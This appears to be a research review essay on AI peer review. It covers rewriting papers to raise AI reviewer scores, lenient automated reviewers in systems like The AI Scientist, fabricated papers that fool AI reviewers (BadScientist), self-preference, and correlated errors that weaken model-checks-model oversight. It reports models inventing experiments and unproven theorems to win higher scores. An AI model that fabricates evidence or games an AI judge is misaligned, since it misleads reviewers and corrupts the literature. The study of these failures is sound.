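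Gusev also cites *Do AI reviewers converge?* (Hou, Zhang et al., EMNLP 2026), which also found that model-generated reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do. The degree of similarity depends on the system's design. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a multi-agent AI reviewer that scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.01 to 0.02 for models specially trained in reviewing.

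### Higher scores without new results

Baumann and colleagues had models rewrite 60 ICLR papers to get better scores from AI reviewers. Nobody ran new experiments or checked the rewritten text. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and increases outnumbered decreases for every reviewer model. OpenAI's models did all the rewriting, and OpenAI's reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, perhaps because models give higher scores to writing from their own family.

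Most of the edits changed tone and framing, and none changed the underlying research. But when the researchers read five papers whose AI review scores had risen by at least a point, they found that the edits had also added an experiment with invented numbers and a theorem without a proof.

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) point out in *Review Arcade* that the instructions in this experiment did not restrict the models to cosmetic edits. They ran a stricter test on 984 papers from the system that handles reviewing for the main computational linguistics conferences, using a fairly small open model as both editor and reviewer. Cosmetic edits raised 36% of scores and lowered 22%. When the model scored unedited papers again, 27% of scores rose and 28% fell, so much of the movement was noise. Instructions adapted from those of Baumann and colleagues had no significant effect.

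Hatzel and colleagues also let the model fabricate evidence. This worked less well than cosmetic editing, although they had expected it to help a great deal. They suggest that methodological changes may have introduced contradictions that the reviewer could detect, or that the model's safety training limited how much it fabricated.

More determined rewriting raises scores further. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) raised AI scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten without changing any paper's methods, data or results. All three experiments used AI reviewers that were smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, so the current size of the effect is uncertain.

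Omitting a paper's limitations does not seem to raise its score from AI reviewers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) deleted statements of limitations and negative results from 21 papers. Compared with deleting the same amount of background text, this lowered the papers' rankings by about one percentile point, which is indistinguishable from no change. Some authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid and punish with rejection.

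### Writing for a known judge

An author who expects a particular model to review a paper can run that model, or a similar one, before submitting and keep whichever draft scores best. Authors can't do this with human reviewers they don't know. If many authors test drafts this way, scores rise, and a conference that accepts a fixed share of papers must raise its threshold. Rewriting then gives little advantage, but authors who refuse to do it fall behind. Hatzel and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Even if AI scores track quality today, they could stop doing so once authors optimize for them.

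Papers may also become more alike. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, rewriting 60 papers raised the average similarity between the opening sections of different papers from 0.497 to 0.529. (They report 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers make only 1,770, so they presumably counted more than one version of each.) They worry that a style rewarded by AI reviewers would disadvantage unconventional research. *AI Review Is a Systemic Risk to Peer Review* (2026) also warns that authors may adopt the styles models prefer and strengthen a scientific monoculture. A single rewrite of 60 papers cannot show how a field's writing would change over several years.

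The effect could carry over into later AI reviewers if developers train them on model-written reviews. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that exposure to such reviews narrowed the range of a model's ratings and made its reviews of the same paper more similar. The experiments covered only two rounds of training and one family of models, and the study does not conclude that this loss of variety is inevitable.

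Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the prompts and model versions they use, so that outsiders can check for bias. But publication would also let authors test and revise their papers using the same AI reviewer before submitting. AAAI kept its prompts secret, while NEJM AI published its own.

### Should clearer writing earn a higher score?

Human reviewers also reward good writing, and with reason, since a badly explained method is hard to check or reuse. A rewrite that makes the argument easier to follow improves the paper even without a new result, so a higher score is fair.

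Baumann and colleagues agree that models can help authors write more clearly, but they object to automatic rewriting that aims to please an AI reviewer and that no author checks. Authors are responsible for everything in their papers, so an unchecked rewrite can expose them to accusations of plagiarism or misconduct. Baumann and colleagues add that papers would become more uniform even if each one became clearer.

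The invented experiment is good evidence for their first point, because rewarding it can't be justified on grounds of clarity. But the researchers did not measure how much of the 0.45-point gain came from fabrications, empty emphasis or better explanations. They also did not ask people to score the original and rewritten papers. If human scores had risen by the same amount, the cause could have been a weakness of reviewers in general or a real improvement in the papers. Hatzel and colleagues call for such a comparison but did not run one either.

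Whether a rewrite should raise a paper's score depends on what the score measures. Better prose can justify a higher mark for presentation and help a reviewer recognize an important result that was buried, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence from a weak experiment. A conference could ask for separate scores and check whether a rewrite raises the one for correctness.

### Do human scores predict acceptance better?

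Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI scores predicted ICLR 2026 decisions. They used AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710.

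Part of this gap comes from the number of reviews behind each average. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and about a fifth of all reviews were labeled as AI-generated, so the human average usually drew on more reviews and was less noisy. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 0.798 and 0.751, a gap less than half the size of the original.

The bigger problem is that the comparison is circular, so it shows how ICLR made its decisions but very little about scientific merit. Area chairs read the reviewers' scores before recommending a decision. If the chairs gave more weight to reviews that seemed to come from a person, human scores would predict acceptance better even if those scores were no better at identifying good research. The same problem applies to the highest figure, 0.884, which came from averaging all the reviews. It may mean that AI reviews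 add useful information, or only that area chairs took every score into account.

Guo avoids some of this circularity by having models review ICLR 2027 submissions privately, before the conference decides on December 16, 2026. No area chair will see these reviews, and Guo has already registered how to test them against the decisions. Using undecided papers also prevents the models from relying on memory. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given only the titles of 60 papers that ICLR had already decided on, it named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly.

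For now, Guo can compare the models only with human reviewers. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's rankings correlated with the average of two reviewers' scores at 0.44, while a third reviewer's score correlated with that average at 0.23. The difference could be due to chance. Some of ICLR's reviewers probably used models, in which case Guo's figures partly measure agreement between models.

### Verdicts that change with the model version

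In the simulation by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from people. Newer models can give much lower scores, as Guo found by giving 20 of them the same papers and instructions.

Reviewers rate papers from 1 to 4 on ICLR's 2027 form, and Guo counts a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, voted to accept 62%, while Opus 5.5, released in September, voted to accept 10%. Opus 5.5 rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected. On 60 papers, an earlier version of Gemini voted to accept 68% and a later version 15%. When the Claude models were told to accept roughly the top 30%, Opus 4.6 still accepted 92% of a smaller set of papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

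The models' rankings of papers changed much less. On 57 papers, the rankings of the two Opus versions correlated at 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. A conference could therefore get fairly stable information from a model's ranking but would have to reset any cutoff score whenever the model changed.

To find the cause, Guo removed the scores from both versions' written reviews and had each version rate both sets. Replacing the old critiques with the new ones lowered the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. After the critiques were rewritten in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model judged that the papers' text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's criticisms and 87% of Opus 4.6's.

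So the newer version found many more problems, mostly with some basis in the paper, and the longer lists led to lower ratings. This resembles Jiaxin Pei's complaint that AI reviewers cannot tell limitations from fatal flaws. GPT-6.1 Sol even gave low ratings of 1 or 2 to 16 of the 20 award-winning papers it did not recognize. Guo concludes that models should look for possible problems and rank papers, while people decide how much the problems matter.

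### Objections to the case against AI reviews

Baumann and colleagues respond to the objection that holding AI to a higher standard is unfair because human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent. They argue that people's errors are scattered and partly cancel out when a conference combines several reviews, while models trained on similar data are likely to share biases, which averaging cannot remove. Similarly, a trick that fools one human reviewer may fail with the next, but one rewriting strategy raised scores from several models. They also point out that nobody can establish that AI is less biased without a true measure of a paper's quality.

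Their data give this reply some support. In the sample of 60 papers, the scores of two AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 and those of two human reviewers at 0.14. If models and people all responded to the same quality and models were simply less noisy, a model's score and a person's should correlate at about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. The actual figure was 0.15, which suggests that the models agree partly about things that people do not see or do not value. This is only a hint, because the sample is small and GPT-5.1's scores did correlate with human scores at 0.26.

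Baumann and colleagues accept that future systems might meet both conditions, but say this does not justify using systems that fail them now. Even with a capable AI reviewer, it would be unclear who answers for its mistakes and whether researchers should give up a task through which they collectively shape their field. In an earlier version of the paper, Baumann and colleagues also said that human judgement becomes more important as AI produces more of the science, and that automating reviews puts that skill at risk.

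They answer the objection that no conference can enforce a ban by saying that they are not asking for one. They want conferences to evaluate a system before it takes over any judgement that affects acceptance, and they distinguish helping a reviewer from replacing one. Their evidence fits this position better than the broader claim that models should not produce reviews. Similarity among AI reviews is most harmful when models make up the whole panel. In the study of Nature-family papers, replacing one of three human reviewers with a model barely reduced the panel's variety. AAAI's labeled AI reviews also included no scores for authors to raise, though a favorable text could still influence the committee.

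Baumann and colleagues point to EMNLP 2026 as an example of careful testing. Authors see the AI reviews only after replying to the human ones, and the AI reviews play no part in decisions. Authors then answer a survey about the AI reviews' accuracy and relevance. The results are meant to help EMNLP, AAAI and other conferences improve their practices, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026). But because acceptance does not depend on the AI reviews, authors have no reason to write for the model, so the test cannot show how reliable the system would be once acceptance depended on it.

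## Papers written by models and judged by models

In the rewriting experiments, models reworded papers about research that people had done. Newer systems also do the research, and some then use a model to judge it. If that judge is too lenient, such a system can produce many weak papers without anyone noticing.

### The AI Scientist

The best-documented example is The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI developed with academic researchers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., Nature, 2026) describes the system. A model proposes ideas in an area of machine learning and searches the literature to discard any that are too close to existing work. It then writes code and runs experiments. In the more autonomous version, the system tries many variants of an experiment in parallel, and at the end of each stage a model picks the most promising one to develop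 further. The system then writes the paper from its notes and plots, and a component called the Automated Reviewer grades it.

The Automated Reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. It writes five reviews based on the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as an area chair and combines them into a decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing gives about 50%. As the comparison figure for human reviewers, they used the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees of 2021.

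| | Human committees | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Rejected papers that it accepts | 17% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it rejects | 52% | 17% |

The team concludes that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people, but it makes the opposite mistakes. Suppose that a system writes 100 papers and only ten deserve acceptance. At these rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 47 of the other 90, and a human committee about 15. (The comparison is inexact, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because the two conferences received different papers.)

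This weakens one of the paper's main claims, that the system's output gets better as the underlying models improve. The Automated Reviewer gave higher scores to papers that the system wrote with newer models or more computing power. But newer models may also write more persuasively, and rewriting alone can raise AI scores. Human grades for the same papers would help show whether the research itself improved.

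The team submitted three papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning, with the organizers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organizers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as agreed in advance. The other two fell short of acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. People did not edit the papers, but they chose the most promising output at each stage and checked that the code worked as intended. The result therefore shows what the system can produce with human selection, but it does not show what the system's own reviewer would have picked.

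Beel and colleagues evaluated The AI Scientist in 2025 and found that coding errors stopped five of twelve experiments (cited in Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*). Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

Agents did no better with expert readers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The researchers behind two papers reviewed agents' versions of their work and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized badly motivated experiments, impenetrable prose and a lack of novelty. The sample is very small, and the reviewers were comparing the agents' work with their own.

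### Agents4Science

In October 2025, an online conference called Agents4Science used AI systems as both authors and reviewers. Its organizers required an AI system as first author and allowed people as co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored every paper from 1 to 6, using instructions that the organizers had tuned to match human scores on past ICLR papers. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. The organizers accepted 48 papers based on both the AI and human reviews.

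| AI reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The three models' scores for the papers were moderately correlated (0.48 on average), but their average scores differed by almost two points. Gemini was the outlier. Its review called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the paper included only the positive results.

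The human experts apparently rated the papers much lower than the models did. If Gemini scored nearly all of the 79 papers above the human expert, the experts' average can't have been more than about 3.3, because the highest possible score is 6. Papers needed a 4 from the models to reach the experts. The experts did not read the 174 papers that the models screened out, so nobody knows how many of those were good.

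The AI reviewers caught some real mistakes. One noticed that a paper's text and table gave different values for the same statistic, and all three pointed out that another paper's abstract contradicted its contents.

The organizers also searched the web for every reference in every submission. In 56% of submissions, they failed to find one or more of the cited works, though a failed search does not prove a work is invented. Authors themselves reported invented references, faulty code and exaggerated claims. Papers with more human involvement did somewhat better. Papers whose authors attributed at least 95% of the work to AI at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers.

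### Do models favor model-written work?

Lenient AI reviewers would do more damage if they were especially lenient toward other models' papers. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own text higher than other text. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that recent models, tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, preferred their own output to better human work. The second finding is more worrying, because a model's preference for its own text does no harm when that text is better.

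*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) is the largest study of this question in peer review, covering more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It estimated from word frequencies how much of each text resembled a model's writing and flagged any text above 15%. These are the average ratings for ICLR 2024 and 2025.

| | Unflagged review | Flagged review | Difference |
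|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Flagged paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Ratings were higher in flagged reviews for both flagged and unflagged papers, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for flagged papers. That looks like favoritism, and adjusting for research area barely changed the gap.

But the table compares different papers, so Sharma and colleagues next looked at 10,945 papers that had received both flagged and unflagged reviews. Flagged reviews scored the same paper higher than unflagged reviews did, by 0.340 points if the paper was flagged and 0.244 points if it was not. The gap between those two figures, 0.096 points, was smaller than the gap in the table and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). They then set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality and repeated the comparison among papers of similar quality.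 No quality group showed a significant gap.

They explain this by saying that reviewers who use models are lenient toward weak papers in general. When the reserved review gave a paper 3 or less, flagged reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points above unflagged ones, but this difference disappeared for better papers. Flagged papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited most from the leniency. Zubeldia and colleagues describe a similar problem in testing AI judges, where a judge that is generous to every system will also look generous to systems from its own family.

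Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 540 ICLR papers. The apparent favoritism was larger this time, at 0.625 points, but GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or 7. A reviewer who gave every paper the same score would seem to favor flagged papers by 0.97 points, because people rate them that much lower (4.15 versus 5.12). GPT-4o showed no significant favoritism when the comparison covered only accepted ICLR papers or the mostly accepted papers available from NeurIPS and ICML.

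This is good evidence against a strong preference for model-assisted writing, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The strongest group contained only 29 flagged papers. Most flagged papers probably also reported research that people had done, so the study provides little evidence about papers like those of The AI Scientist.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write a paper on the same keywords as each one. Running real experiments would have cost too much, so the models predicted the results. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers did not let a model-written paper claim a bigger improvement than its human counterpart. AI reviewers still scored the model-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on a ten-point scale.

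The researchers then showed people the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers' preference was strongest. These judges preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one in 33.3%. Because the pairs were selected this way, the results don't show what people would think of the other 85. But the AI reviewers had, on average, rated predicted results above real ones. The main reviewer, GPT-5.5, comes from a different company than the models that wrote the papers, so a preference for its own text cannot fully explain this.

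Newer models distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones better than GPT-4o did. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), three of them rated accepted ICLR papers higher than rejected ones. Leniency now depends heavily on the model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that the models it tested still rated papers higher than people did, and that 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend". But Guo found that the latest Claude model rejected most papers.

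### Fabricated papers

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) ran a harder test, of whether AI reviewers can recognize a paper with no research behind it. GPT-5 wrote papers on AI topics with invented data and no experiments, and three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. The researchers set two acceptance thresholds by running the same reviewers on 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. The stricter threshold gave the acceptance rate closest to ICLR's actual 31.7%. A real paper scoring at the looser threshold would have had an estimated 50% chance of acceptance by people.

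| How GPT-5 made the paper persuasive | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
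| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Even at the stricter threshold, the panel accepted every type of fabricated paper at least as often as ICLR accepts real ones. It most often accepted papers with implausibly good results, which might have made a human expert suspicious.

The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper and still gave it an accepting score. Of the three, only o3 raised concerns regularly, and it gave accepting scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had doubts about, depending on the type of paper. The o4-mini reviewer flagged fewer than one paper in ten and gave at least half of those an accepting score. An editor who looked only at the scores would have missed these warnings.

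Jiang and colleagues then gave the reviewers 50 real and 50 fabricated papers and told them to check explicitly for fabrication. The share of papers that drew a concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. o3 flagged 81.6% of the fabricated papers and 44.9% of the real ones, while the other two models did no better than guessing. The researchers recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval before accepting any paper with an integrity concern. That would make the warning affect the decision, but with so many false alarms it would also give senior reviewers a lot of extra work.

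The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show that people would have done better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 human reviewers found about a third of ten planted major errors, and 68% missed that a paper's results did not support its conclusions.

Current AI reviewers are also much better at finding errors than this experiment might suggest. The strongest system in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found 71.6% of planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system found 71 of them. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. That is a bad sign for detecting fabrication, because a skillfully fabricated paper need not contradict itself, and the missing experiment is also a kind of omission.

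### How the loop could feed itself

These weaknesses could reinforce one another. If AI reviewers give high scores to polished but empty papers, more of those papers enter the literature. Authors and AI agents then imitate them, developers train new models on them, and the next generation of AI reviewers may give such papers even higher scores. Researchers have tested some of these steps but not the whole sequence.

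| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI reviewers give high scores to polished but unsound papers | Measured in experiments, mostly with older models |
| The scores influence which papers conferences accept | Partly measured, but only by observation |
| Authors and agents produce more papers of the kind that succeeds | Mostly conjecture |
| Accepted papers shape later research and the training of new models | Conjecture as far as model-written papers are concerned |
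| The reviewers' preference becomes stronger | Not measured |

Sharma and colleagues found that ratings in reviews flagged as written with a model's help matched the final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for other reviews. Area chairs therefore do not seem to ignore the flagged reviews. The researchers also flagged up to 49% of the area chairs' own summaries at ICLR 2025. Among papers with the same scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher if the summary was flagged, perhaps only because chairs use models more when they write up acceptances.

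The third step already happens inside The AI Scientist, where a model's judgement determines which experiments the system develops. The fourth is an ambition of its creators. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, looks forward to communities of AI agents in which each discovery builds on the system's earlier ones. Science normally progresses this way when the earlier discoveries are sound, but if a lenient reviewer has let errors through, later work will build on them.

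In the study that comes closest to measuring the last two steps, training a model on AI-written reviews made its later reviews more alike. The study did not train models on papers.

Liu and colleagues use game theory to show how such a loop could sustain itself. In their model, authors choose between research aimed at acceptance and riskier exploratory research, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick assessment based on surface signals. Let x be the share of authors who aim at acceptance and y the share of assessments that are quick. Then

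advantage to an author of aiming at acceptance = α + βy

advantage to a reviewer of assessing quickly = γ + κx.

If β and κ are positive, quick reviewing and writing for acceptance each make the other more rewarding. Quick reviewers favor papers written for acceptance, and because those papers are easy to produce, they add to the workload that pushes reviewers to assess papers quickly.

In the researchers' example, an acceptance is worth 1 to an author. Producing a paper aimed at acceptance reduces the author's payoff by 0.1, and producing an exploratory one reduces it by 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of papers aimed at acceptance and 65% of exploratory ones, while quick reviewers accept 65% and 45%. When all reviewing is careful, aiming at acceptance saves 0.1 in production but lowers the expected reward by 0.2, so its net advantage, α, is −0.1. When all reviewing is quick, it saves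 0.1 and raises the expected reward by 0.2, for a net advantage of 0.3. The increase of 0.4 is β. Authors are better off aiming at acceptance once more than a quarter of assessments are quick. With γ at −0.2 and κ at 0.4, reviewers are better off assessing quickly once more than half of authors aim at acceptance.

From almost any starting point, this imaginary field ends up with either everyone writing exploratory papers and reviewing carefully, or everyone writing for acceptance and reviewing quickly. Reviewers accept 65% of papers in both cases. But if a paper aimed at acceptance has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the second outcome produces 40% less value, and the loss would not show up in publication counts.

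Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured β or κ. They also assume that exploratory papers are worth more than papers aimed at acceptance. If the reverse were true, the second outcome would be the better one. The model is useful mainly because its loop can arise without reviewers favoring AI-written text, as long as quick assessments reward the wrong papers and reviewers' workload tempts them to rely on such assessments. The lack of clear favoritism in the data from Sharma and colleagues is therefore only limited reassurance.

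### Evidence from outside the loop

Breaking the loop of models judging papers written by models requires evidence that does not depend on how convincing a paper looks. The most direct evidence is replication by an independent group. An invented result will usually fail to replicate, however well a model has presented it. Liu and colleagues suggest paying independent contributors to reproduce a claim, find a decisive counterexample or document a correction, and holding confirmations and refutations to the same standard of evidence. Prediction markets could help decide which claims to check first.

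An option that takes fewer resources is to inspect the records of the work. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues that audited papers from two automated research systems for hidden flaws, such as test data leaking into training. Auditors were right 53.7% of the time when they saw only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when they had access to the records. Journals can also use Registered Reports, in which they review a study's plan before anyone knows the results, so that impressive results cannot influence that first decision.

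In the example by Liu and colleagues, careful audits guarantee a recovery only if they decide the outcome of more than 75% of submissions. A temporary reward for careful reviewing can also work, but only if it lasts until enough authors and reviewers have changed their habits.

Replication shows whether a claim is correct, not whether it matters, and many conceptual papers make no claim that can be tested soon. Liu and colleagues want experts to keep assessing such papers, and warn that rewards for checking could draw researchers toward small claims that are easy to test. The replication must also be independent of the original work. Running the same code again will reproduce its bugs, and a second model that writes its own code will help only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first.

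## Experiments on whether models make the same mistakes

Researchers have mostly measured how often models make the same mistakes by using short questions with known answers, because research papers have no answer key.

### Two judges

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) defines false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. False agreement is the worst case for anyone who uses one model to check another, because people usually look closer only when the two disagree.

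Suppose the first judge accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second accepts a share p₂. If their errors are independent, the share of false claims that both accept is p₁p₂. In practice, the overlap is usually larger. The correlation ρ measures the extra overlap. It is 0 if the errors are independent and positive if the judges tend to accept the same false claims.

By definition, ρ is the covariance of the two errors divided by the product of their standard deviations. If FA is the share of false claims that both judges accept, the covariance is FA − p₁p₂. An error that occurs with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Solving for FA gives

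FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap due to correlation. For judges that accept 10% and 5% of false claims, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation | False agreement | Share of the better judge's errors that the other judge catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

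False agreement cannot exceed 5% because the better judge accepts only 5% of false claims. In the last row, the other judge also accepts all of those claims, so adding its check catches no more errors. Testing each judge separately would give the same error rates in all three cases.

### Panels

The hope that adding judges will reduce errors goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter on a yes-or-no question is right more than half the time and votes independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. Independence means that, for a given correct answer, one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. With nine voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time if they vote independently, but only 70% of the time if they always vote alike.

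A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a correlated panel is worth. When n judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The panel is therefore as noisy as a smaller independent one with

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges barely helps, because the total cannot exceed one divided by the correlation, or about 2.6.

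In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli marked each answer as right or wrong, calculated the correlation between errors for each of the 36 pairs of models, and put the average (0.391) into the formula, which gave 2.18 effective votes.

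The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. The majority was right about 94% of the time in a simulation of independent judges that had the same error patterns and allowed for some items being harder than others. When all nine real judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if they were independent.

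In this test, a model is wrong when it disagrees with the majority of 100 people, so some of the models' shared errors could be reasonable minority readings. Such readings do not explain the result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. They were worth 1.99 votes on a different test, in which models chose the better of two chatbot responses and the correct choices were fixed in advance.

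A panel with few effective votes can still be useful, because the formula describes noise in the judges' average error, not the accuracy of their majority vote. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied Kohli's method to labels for online shopping. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points on three of the four tests, but identifying that judge requires an answer key.

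The formula also relies on an average over pairs, which doesn't determine how often three or more judges fail together. For example, suppose three judges each err half the time and the errors of any two are independent. The pairwise correlations are then zero, but all three judges could be wrong together a quarter of the time or never.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in a pool that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. Voting among these models could not produce the correct answer to any of those 17 problems, because none of the models had it.

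Extra checks can also go to the wrong cases. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that another check would change the verdict mainly when the vote is close, and that average independence is a poor guide to where this happens. It mentions a system that runs a logic-checking program when five models split three to two. That is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it will never catch an error on which all five models agree.

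### Do better models err more alike?

Two studies presented at ICML in 2025 found that models do make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

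Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of how confident the models are. It starts with the observed agreement, which is the chance that two models would pick the same option given the probabilities they assign to each. It then calculates the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The similarity is

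(observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

so 0 means no more agreement than chance. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The researchers explain that when a judge shares a model's mistake, it marks the wrong answer as correct, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself.

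The main objection is that the baseline doesn't account for differences in question difficulty. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will look correlated even if nothing else connects them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed leaderboard data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote one of the 2025 studies. Much of the excess correlation disappeared in the reanalysis, and some of it became slightly negative.

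However, this method can hide real similarity. If every model in a sample shares a weakness, the analysis treats the affected questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between those models also disappeared, then returned as the researchers added models from other companies. On the larger leaderboard, models still clustered by developer and family, which the researchers accept as evidence of some real similarity.

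This dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the risk. The false agreement formula uses the whole correlation, whatever its cause, and a false result still gets through if two judges both accept it because it is hard to check. But a very different judge would help with a blind spot that comes from training, and might not help with a claim that every judge finds hard to check.

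Evidence from 2026 on whether the trend continues is mixed. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that across 58 models from six companies, later releases tended to give more conventional answers. The correlation with release order was weak (0.27), and an unusual answer is not necessarily an error. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that agreement between models grew over generations while their agreement with human readers leveled off. The paper calls this trend suggestive, and only two of its four predictions about newer models came true.

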